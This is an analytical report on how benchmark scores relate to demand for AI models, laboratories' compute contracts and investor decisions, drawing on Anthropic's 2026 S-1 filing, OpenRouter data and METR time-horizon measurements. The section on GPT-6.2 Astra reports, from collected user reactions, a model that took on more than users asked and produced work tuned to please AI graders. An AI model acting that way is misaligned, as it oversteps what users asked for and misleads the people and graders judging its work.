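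Their other comparison avoids this problem. For each proprietary model in use between June and August 2025, they looked for an open model that both scored higher and cost less. Averaged over four benchmarks, such an alternative existed for 79% of the tokens that went to proprietary models. Qwen 3 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67% and on LiveCodeBench by 52% to 46%. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

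If buyers had chosen by score and price alone, they would have switched. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or unease about foreign models may explain why they didn't. The benchmarks may also have missed something that customers valued, in which case buyers were responding to quality. Under either explanation, the published score did not determine the purchase. Consistent with this, Lisk found that when one product's price changed, customers moved about 15 times more readily between products of the same type, open or proprietary, than between types. A higher score for an open model may therefore mean little to a company that considers only proprietary ones.

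This gap may not have lasted. The investor Tunguz found in June 2026 that open models had reached 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, compared with an average of about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data. He links the growth to new releases. Customers may have needed time to act on the scores and prices of 2025, or the newer open models may have been better in ways that mattered to them. The rise in token share also overstates the change in revenue share. If open models were still 87% cheaper, as they were in 2025, a 69% share of tokens would bring in less than a quarter of the revenue.

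All these figures come from a narrow part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles about 1% of spending on access to models through programming interfaces, and the figures exclude chatbot subscriptions. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they probably react to new ones faster than most companies do.

### How buyers say they choose

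Interviews help explain why purchases don't always follow scores. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews about leaderboards with eight computer scientists from four subfields. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide to narrow their choices. Colleagues' recommendations mattered more in the final decision. Those who study language processing felt the most pressure to compare their results with the top-ranked models.

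The eight academics' account suggests that scores play a limited role, though this group can't represent business buyers. Customers may use scores to choose which models to try, then decide whether to pay based on the trial. If so, a laboratory would lose many customers by falling far behind on well-known benchmarks but gain few by moving from second place to first.

Many surveys of business buyers come from companies with an interest in the results. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys of demand for models by the software company Kong and by Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures, two venture capital firms that have invested in OpenRouter. A more neutral survey from the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, covers how much companies spend on AI but not how they choose a model. Companies spent $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase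 of about 52%. When budgets rise that fast, a laboratory can increase its revenue without gaining market share.

Consumers probably pay even less attention to scores. In an online discussion of time-horizon measurements, a laboratory employee wrote that outsiders exaggerate how much laboratories care about benchmarks. The employee argued that these companies now have hundreds of millions of users, and that a normal user choosing between two providers neither knows nor cares about the results. Laboratory employees have a motive to play down the race for scores, but the claim is plausible for chatbot subscribers, who may never see a benchmark. It is weaker for businesses, whose engineers may read release announcements, and for the makers of coding apps, who choose a default model for many users.

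### Revenue in 2026

The strongest evidence that relative quality affects demand is how quickly the laboratories' revenues have changed. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced when they raised money. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. In March, OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. In about three months, Anthropic went from well below OpenAI's March level to nearly twice that level.

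These figures come from company announcements, not audited annual results. The two companies may also count sales through cloud providers differently, which would affect the comparison between them more than the growth of either one. Anthropic's growth was sustained. CNN Chile reported that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If January and February each brought in about a twelfth of $14 billion, the other seven months averaged more than $4 billion each.

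If companies expected their AI spending to grow by only about 50% over a whole year, general budget growth can't explain a threefold rise in three months. Customers can also switch quickly. On Azure, most firms that used several models put more than 90% of their tokens through one, so a firm that changes its main model moves almost all of its spending. Peterson cites reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts. On OpenRouter, programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release.

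Anthropic's position on a public leaderboard is a much weaker explanation for the tripling of its revenue. On the usual Elo scale, its 22-point lead over OpenAI on Arena in March 2026 means that voters would prefer Anthropic's reply only about 53% of the time. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) reports that by November the top of the rankings had become more crowded and usage more spread out among developers.

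Models with close chat ratings could still differ widely in the quality of their paid work. Anthropic may have pulled ahead at writing software, where customers pay for strong models and use them heavily. But its revenue could also have risen because its coding agent was a better product, because companies pushed their staff to use AI, or because Anthropic had enough chips to serve customers it had been turning away. Peterson points out that new capacity can bring in revenue when demand exceeds supply, and Anthropic credits its earlier purchases of capacity with part of its 2026 performance.

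Some growth in demand comes from customers who have already chosen a supplier. Peterson cites an OpenAI finding that output tokens rose about fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026 among firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's subscription for large organisations. Better models may still have led these firms to use it more.

A laboratory whose model leads in valuable work can probably shift billions of dollars of customer spending within months, provided it has a usable product and enough chips to serve the demand. The published score probably adds little for customers who can test the model themselves, but it should matter more for those who can't, or who need a reason to try a new supplier.

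### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored well on benchmarks but was received poorly, according to results and reactions collected by the blogger thezvi. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. It matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and raised the best result on a robotics benchmark from 20% to 41%. In OpenAI's own charts, its new models scored about as well as Anthropic's best models at a much lower cost.

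Most of the feedback was still negative. According to thezvi, Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what users wanted, took on more than they had asked for, and was good at producing work that AI graders would rate highly. Every, a company with a 30-person team that tests models before release, said that nobody there who tried Astra had switched back to it. Its staff found that Astra wrote worse than earlier models and stopped too soon when asked to build complete programs.

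People with hard technical problems were happier. One reported finishing a mathematics project after two months of work with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Their tasks were much like those on the benchmarks, with a clear goal and an answer they could check. Customers who wanted a good essay or a sensible interpretation of a vague request needed abilities that most scores did not reflect.

The praise and complaints don't measure usage, and people who post about new models are not typical customers. A subscriber who dislikes Astra may keep paying OpenAI and use its cheaper model, Sol. Some people who preferred Anthropic's models had those models delegate difficult subtasks to Astra, so OpenAI could gain usage from people who didn't want to work with Astra directly. High scores may help with this kind of sale, since the other model writes the instructions and the user can judge the result.

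OpenAI already knew about part of the problem. In his launch message, Altman called the new models very smart but wrote that the company needed to do more to make them nice to work with and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. Most customers had not yet tried Astra, so the change in priorities can't have been a response to lost sales of that model.

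## How contracts for computing capacity are sized

Customers can move billions of dollars from one laboratory to another within months, but a laboratory can't add chips nearly that fast. It contracts for most of its capacity long before it knows how good its models will be, or how many people will pay to use them, when the chips arrive.

The fullest public account of these orders is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, added third-quarter results and a total for its contracts on November 2, and amended it again on November 10. The figures deserve more trust than those in a launch announcement because the company is liable for false statements in the filing, but it wrote the explanations for people who might buy its shares.

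### Ordering a year or more ahead

Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The company records the cost when the machines become available, so its compute spending in any quarter depends largely on forecasts from the year before. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this happened because demand surged after it had already fixed its amount of compute.

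On that schedule, capacity that arrived in the second quarter of 2026 came from orders Anthropic placed between about October 2024 and June 2025. For most of that time, its newest published scores were for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any benchmark results that influenced the size of those orders came from models that customers had mostly stopped using by the time the chips arrived.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead halves every six to 12 months. At that rate, a laboratory eight points ahead when it orders capacity would be one to four points ahead at delivery. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a current lead is a poor reason to sign a contract that starts in a year and runs for five years.

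A laboratory that orders too little can rent capacity at short notice for a higher price. Anthropic bought $5 billion of this short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its total compute spending rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion in three months. Revenue rose more slowly, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* calculates that revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed short-term capacity for most of its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic still expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

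The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* draws on interviews with 14 people, including investors and people who know the company. It reports that Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet demand after its coding agent, Claude Code, became a hit in 2025. The company limited free use of its products and raised some prices. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amount of compute the company needed as a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts in a few months. Two people who know its plans expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and said it aimed to double that in 2027.

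### What enters the forecast

Anthropic has not published its forecasting method, but its filing and the reporting on it reveal some of what the company has to estimate.

The size of a contract depends partly on how much customers are expected to use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited its 1,127% revenue growth over the previous year to model and product releases that expanded usage and adoption. This is the closest the company comes to linking capability to capacity, but releases change much besides benchmark scores.

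A better model can also reduce the compute that each customer needs. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, which it released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. If the whole reduction came from efficiency, customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to need as much compute as before.

Serving customers takes only a minority of Anthropic's compute. For the rest, the company has to estimate how large its future training runs and experiments will be, and internal results such as scaling laws can plausibly affect that estimate. A laboratory that expects a much better model from ten times the compute has a reason to order more even if it expects no change in sales.

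Customer contracts give Anthropic limited help in planning how much capacity to buy. At the end of September, customers had committed to about $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than a fifth of what Anthropic owes its own suppliers over the following 12 months. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

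Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered all the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, but about half of the revenue it expects in 2028.

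Model quality probably enters this projection through sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, links the slower growth of the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. People had disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a seasonal dip as possible causes. Anthropic still added capacity. Its rental agreements with SpaceX grew from about $45 billion in May to as much as $84.5 billion in the draft that reporters saw in late September. A company that is already turning customers away can lose some sales to a rival and still need more chips.

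### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left the total value of its commitments blank in the October filing, and journalists calculated their own totals. They counted different contracts, disagreeing mainly over chip leases, contracts without a fixed price, and smaller deals that Anthropic did not describe.

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story about the confidential September draft, covers six partners. After the public filing, Tom's Hardware added up nine deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a MarketWatch estimate with the same upper figure and warns that the estimate mixes firm obligations with possible spending. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*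 (2026), which summarises a Fortune article, gives a smaller total. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's own figure rose slightly in the second amendment to its filing.

| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud computing only; about $750 billion with chip leases |
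| At least $518 billion | CNA, September | Six partners, including up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and $20 billion for AMD |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News, October | $417 billion of agreements plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | Nine deals, including $145–170 billion without a fixed price |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | All purchase and lease commitments with a fixed price |
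| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The updated total |

The $807 billion tally and the $900.9 billion total cover partly different contracts. Anthropic leaves out contracts with no fixed dollar amount, chiefly an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's. Without those, the press tally falls to about $637 billion, and Anthropic's November 2 total is about $258 billion higher. Anthropic's total includes short-term commitments, leases that have not started and agreements signed after September. It probably also includes data-centre deals that the tally missed, such as a $50 billion agreement with Fluidstack, a company that builds and rents out computing sites.

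If the contracts without a fixed price go ahead, Anthropic could pay $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion in all. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between then and 2045. The amount due in the year to September 2027 is $70.7 billion, a more useful figure to compare with a year's revenue or a rival's annual budget.

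### Who pays if the capacity is not needed

Many of these contracts are "take or pay", meaning the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google by July 2033, it must pay Google the difference. Its contract with Amazon has similar terms. Anthropic can't leave its Broadcom leases except after a default, or its Microsoft contract unless Microsoft seriously breaks the agreement or fails to deliver.

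Some contracts are looser. Nscale, another rental company, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Contracts worth about $213.8 billion, or 24% of the November 2 total, either allow Anthropic to leave or depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining three-quarters are firm, which is consistent with the September draft, where Anthropic classed about 80% of $518 billion as firm.

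Anthropic therefore carries most of the risk that demand will fall short. It also carries some of the risk of late delivery, since it cannot sell computing power that has not arrived. Suppliers and lenders carry the risk that Anthropic stops paying. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion arrangement in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

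Broadcom has agreed that, if Anthropic defaults, it will pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, suit fewer users than Nvidia's, so an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease again.

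Lenders accepted similar risks before Anthropic had the revenue to justify them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind an infrastructure plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before revenue jumped. They were relying on a forecast, but Broadcom had promised conditional support for much of the debt used for chips, which was about $35 billion.

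### When a score would change an order

A simple calculation shows how good a forecast has to be. Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical laboratory, can order an extra block of capacity for delivery next year. The block costs c and earns p if demand turns out to be high. If demand is low, it earns nothing and Larkfield still pays. If q is the probability of high demand, the expected profit is

q · p − c

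and Larkfield should order when q is greater than c/p. If the block costs $1 billion and earns $2.08 billion, matching Anthropic's ratio for the second quarter of 2026, the break-even probability is 1/2.08, or about 48%.

A test result matters to this decision only if it moves q across that line. Suppose a good result on an internal test appears 70% of the time when demand will be high and 45% of the time when it won't. Larkfield can then update its forecast with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

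| q before the test | q after a good result | q after a poor result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 12% | Don't order in either case |
| 40% | 51% | 27% | Order only after a good result |
| 70% | 78% | 56% | Order in either case |

The same result changes Larkfield's decision only in the middle row. The decision also depends on how strong the evidence is. A public benchmark score might add little to what Larkfield's staff already knew. If a good score appeared 55% of the time before high demand and 50% of the time otherwise, it would raise a 40% forecast of high demand only to 42%, and Larkfield would not order.

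A real laboratory also chooses how much to buy. Suppose that it can order up to five blocks and thinks there is a 90% chance of needing the first, then 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% for the second to fifth. It should order three. An evaluation result that raised every probability by five points would bring the fourth to 50% and justify ordering that block too. With many small blocks, almost any change in the forecast changes the order slightly, so the sharp cutoff in the simple version exaggerates how often a score makes no difference.

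The 48% figure is much less certain than it looks, because $2.08 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, while the decision depends on what the next dollar earns. From the first quarter of 2026 to the second, revenue rose by about $6.8 billion and compute spending by about $2.2 billion, or roughly $3 of revenue for each extra dollar of compute. From the second quarter to the third, the increases were $5.4 billion and $4.3 billion, or about $1.25 per dollar. The break-even probability would be about a third using the first ratio and 80% using the second. Neither ratio is a true marginal return, since some of the extra compute went to research and some of the revenue might have come anyway.

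Counting only the compute that serves customers changes the threshold. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving, a ratio of 6.8, which would put the threshold at about 15%. A laboratory sure of customer demand would then order capacity even on a weak forecast, but this ratio excludes the cost of developing the model that those customers want.

The threshold also depends on whether a company can use spare capacity or rent capacity later. Anthropic, for example, can give idle chips to its researchers. If spare capacity were worth half its cost to Larkfield's researchers, the threshold would fall from 48% to about 32%. If Larkfield could rent the same capacity next year for $1.5 billion, ordering now would save money only if the probability of high demand exceeded 67%. In a shortage, however, it may find nothing to rent, which is a good reason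 to order early even if high demand is less likely.

### Conditions on suppliers' investments

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors, and some of their money arrives in stages. The publicly known conditions for releasing it concern deliveries, leases and revenue. A clause that released an instalment when a model reached a given score would be direct evidence that scores drive spending, but no such clause is publicly known.

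InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as the two companies reach milestones, while Anthropic committed to spend about $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic (2026) counted $5 billion from Amazon in its May funding round, as part of $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. According to capefearadvisors' reading of Amazon's quarterly report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion more and has offered a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. UA.News lists up to $15 billion of potential financing from Amazon, which together with the option would make up the further $20 billion.

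If that reading is right, the main milestones are Amazon's own deliveries. Google and AMD also link part of their funding to Anthropic's lease payments or to the start-up of their equipment. Such terms make money available as bills fall due, regardless of the model's capabilities. There may be an unpublished condition about model performance, but nothing in these accounts suggests one.

Broadcom's terms come closest to making a contract depend on the laboratory's success. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover certain lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price. At the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an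 extra $1.68 billion a year. A poor model could trigger these terms by losing customers, but a poor benchmark score alone would not.

### SpaceX, OpenAI and the cloud companies

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, is unusual because the data centres already existed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports, citing SpaceX's share-sale filing, that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. The full fee comes to $3.75 billion a quarter. If Anthropic classes the deal as short-term, it would account for most of the $5 billion of short-term compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter.

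By October Anthropic and SpaceX had enlarged the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Leaving would then cost Anthropic roughly three months of payments, about $9 billion, so its binding commitment is much smaller than the headline figure. The short notice also means SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models.

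OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so outsiders know its totals better than its terms. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. His total covers a set of deals and doesn't show how much OpenAI would owe if it used less capacity. Comparing it with Anthropic's $900.9 billion to decide which company is more committed would repeat the mistake of the press tallies.

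Early in 2026, three owners of data centres, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, said they planned to spend more that year mainly because of customer demand, which Microsoft said it could not fully meet. Amazon also cited chips, robotics and satellites. Meta, which owns data centres but has little cloud business, cited its superintelligence laboratory and its existing products.

Laboratories' contracts are part of that customer demand. Google can count Anthropic's minimum of $121.3 billion as future business when it decides how much to build. A laboratory that becomes too optimistic after a good test result can therefore lead its supplier to build too much, because the supplier sees only a signed order. The supplier has some protection because the laboratory owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity, but only while the laboratory can pay.

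### When chips and power are scarce

Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and it expects compute availability to be the main limit on future demand for advanced AI. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in September that the industry was very short of the power and labour it needed. During such a shortage, a good benchmark score can change who gets chips without increasing the number of chips available.

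Suppose suppliers have 100,000 chips to rent next quarter, and Larkfield and a rival laboratory have been renting 50,000 each. After a strong test result, Larkfield decides it can use 80,000. Suppliers raise their prices until the two laboratories together want only 100,000, perhaps 60,000 for Larkfield and 40,000 for its rival. Total spending rises and 10,000 chips go to Larkfield instead of its rival, but the total computing power stays the same.

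SpaceXAI's data centres are an example of capacity moving between rivals. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that xAI, as the company was then called, could not use its Colossus 1 site and was handing it to Anthropic. A leaderboard would not have predicted this, since xAI stood just behind Anthropic on Arena in March 2026. Two months later Anthropic, which had customers waiting, was renting machines from xAI, which apparently had too few.

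A laboratory's success can also make suppliers more cautious about selling it capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports on a leaked draft of the S-1, says Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. Amazon and Microsoft also have more orders than they can fill. A model that beats Google's could therefore increase Anthropic's need for Google's chips while giving Google a reason to keep more of them for itself.

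Over a longer period, higher prices do bring in new capacity. Anthropic has turned to former cryptocurrency miners, which already have land and power connections, and has explored converting old coal plants and factories. It used to want large sites but now considers some as small as 50 megawatts. TeraWulf, a former miner that is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, competed for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. The two companies asked the local union for the names of electricians who would travel from other areas, which made the project more expensive.

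## Scores in the decisions of investors and markets

No known clause in Anthropic's supplier deals depends on a model's score, but investors in a laboratory can give scores as much weight as they like. Some have named the capability results that impressed them. The dates and sums involved help show whether those results could have changed what they spent.

### A biology exam and Microsoft's $10 billion

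In mid-2022 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without training on its questions. Gates thought that passing the exam, which American secondary-school students take for university credit, would require critical thinking. GeekWire reports that he expected the challenge to take two or three years. By September OpenAI had a model that got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and did very well on the written ones. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates says this was one of two technology demonstrations in his lifetime that struck him as revolutionary, along with one of the graphical user interface in 1980.

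Four months after the exam, Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI (Bass, 2023). Microsoft had started on the investment before Gates set the challenge, so the exam result did not start the process. The evidence came out in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GeekWire's account of the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried in an April 2022 email that Microsoft would end up like IBM, which had lost its lead in personal computing to Microsoft, then its young software supplier. Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion more in OpenAI at the time.

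Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI despite Gates's doubts. Fortune reports that when the company made its first investment, in 2019, Gates told Nadella that Nadella was going to burn the billion dollars. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft put in another $2 billion in 2021. OnMSFT's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses his "eureka moment" with AI* (2023) quotes an interview in which Nadella says he became convinced with GPT-3. Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to that model since 2020, so its staff could judge OpenAI's work without an exam.

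The exam could still have affected the final decision, because Microsoft did not announce the deal until nine months after Nadella's email. A poor result in September might have delayed or reduced the investment. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and by January its popularity was much better evidence of what the models were worth. The only board memo from January to become public contains a projection that Microsoft would receive $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a target, and a footnote in the memo allowed for it to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The deal capped Microsoft's returns at the time, so the figure probably reflects the contract's terms more than a forecast of the models' abilities.

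The investment changed who got computing power. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. The exam changed Gates's mind about the technology, but nothing in the public record connects the exam to Microsoft's decision to divert the machines.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Gates saw his result at a private demonstration, but investors in 2026 could look at a public chart from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the chart closely for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off. Some people have said that the chart is holding up the global stock market, which the article describes as perhaps only a slight exaggeration.

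The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated the horizon of the best models of the time at about 110 minutes.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. Skilled contractors attempt most of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three contractors need two, four and eight hours, the task counts as a four-hour task. The AI model then tries each task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results. One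 way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time a task takes a human. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Take a model with h = 5 hours and b = 0.6 (an invented value). It has a 72% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task. The same curve reaches 80% at about 30 minutes, so the horizon is ten times shorter for someone who wants the model to succeed four times out of five.

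People often misread the result. A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. METR's contractors knew nothing about the projects in advance, so its two-hour tasks resemble what a new hire could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

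### Sequoia's bet on the trend

In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital built a forecast on this chart. Sequoia's *2026: This is AGI* calls the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Assuming that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, Sequoia expected that by 2028 they would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day, by 2034 a full year and by 2037 a century.

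The firm put the current level at about 30 minutes of reliable work. If a day of work is 8 hours, a year 2,000 and a century 200,000, the firm's dates follow from that starting point to within about a year. The dates would be much earlier with a doubling time of four months, the rate that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's plot.

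| Starting point | Doubling time | A day | A year | A century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia's published dates | 7 months | 2028 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 30 minutes in January 2026 | 7 months | 2028 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 30 minutes in January 2026 | 4 months | 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 12 hours in February 2026 | 4 months | Already passed | 2028 | 2030 |

The last row uses METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a few weeks after Sequoia's essay. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts an earlier guess that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, up from about five hours for the previous leader, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 covered more than half of that distance, measured in doublings, within two and a half months.

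Sequoia did not say what success rate it meant by "reliably". If it meant about 80%, its 30-minute figure was consistent with a 50% horizon of several hours, and models were still some way from a full day. At a 50% success rate, a model had passed one day almost two years before the date the essay gave.

Both the length and the speed are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At four months per doubling, the ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test could hardly set an upper limit. When METR expanded its task set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks (METR, 2026). In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

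The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size would move Sequoia's dates by about eight months.

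AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even if some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid rise in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models went from about 4 minutes to 40, was within this easier range. An investor who treats every doubling as equal progress may misjudge which years had the fastest progress.

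It is also doubtful how well the chart applies to the paid work that Sequoia wants agents to do. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that agents there manage far shorter tasks than the trend implies. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

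Sequoia's essay mentions no specific investment or sum, so it can't show that the chart affected any particular spending. In it, Sequoia advises founders to build products around long-running agents, and founders who follow this advice pay the laboratories mostly for inference. Sequoia based its argument partly on METR's figures and partly on its own impression that Claude Code and similar tools had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks. It thanked employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for reading drafts.

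A somewhat different doubling time would probably not have changed the advice, since Sequoia was already enthusiastic about one of seven months, but a flat line would have been harder to ignore. The chart seems most likely to influence investors who have no other way to judge the models. Critics disagree about whether METR bears any responsibility for how those investors use it.

### PitchBook's scoring of Anthropic

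PitchBook, which sells data on private companies to investors, treats benchmark scores as a small part of a wider assessment. Its analyst Rolfes (2026) set out the method in March in *Ranking the AI Giants*, which rates each company from 1 to 10 on five dimensions and takes a weighted average. Anthropic received 7.4, which PitchBook raised to 8.2 in June.

| Dimension | Weight | March | June | Effect on the total |
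|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue relative to capital raised | 20% | 7 | 6.5 | −0.10 |
| Quality of revenue | 25% | 9 | 9.2 | +0.05 |
| Independence in compute | 15% | 5 | 8 | +0.45 |
| Governance | 20% | 7 | 8 | +0.20 |
| Durability of its competitive advantage | 20% | 8 | 9 | +0.20 |

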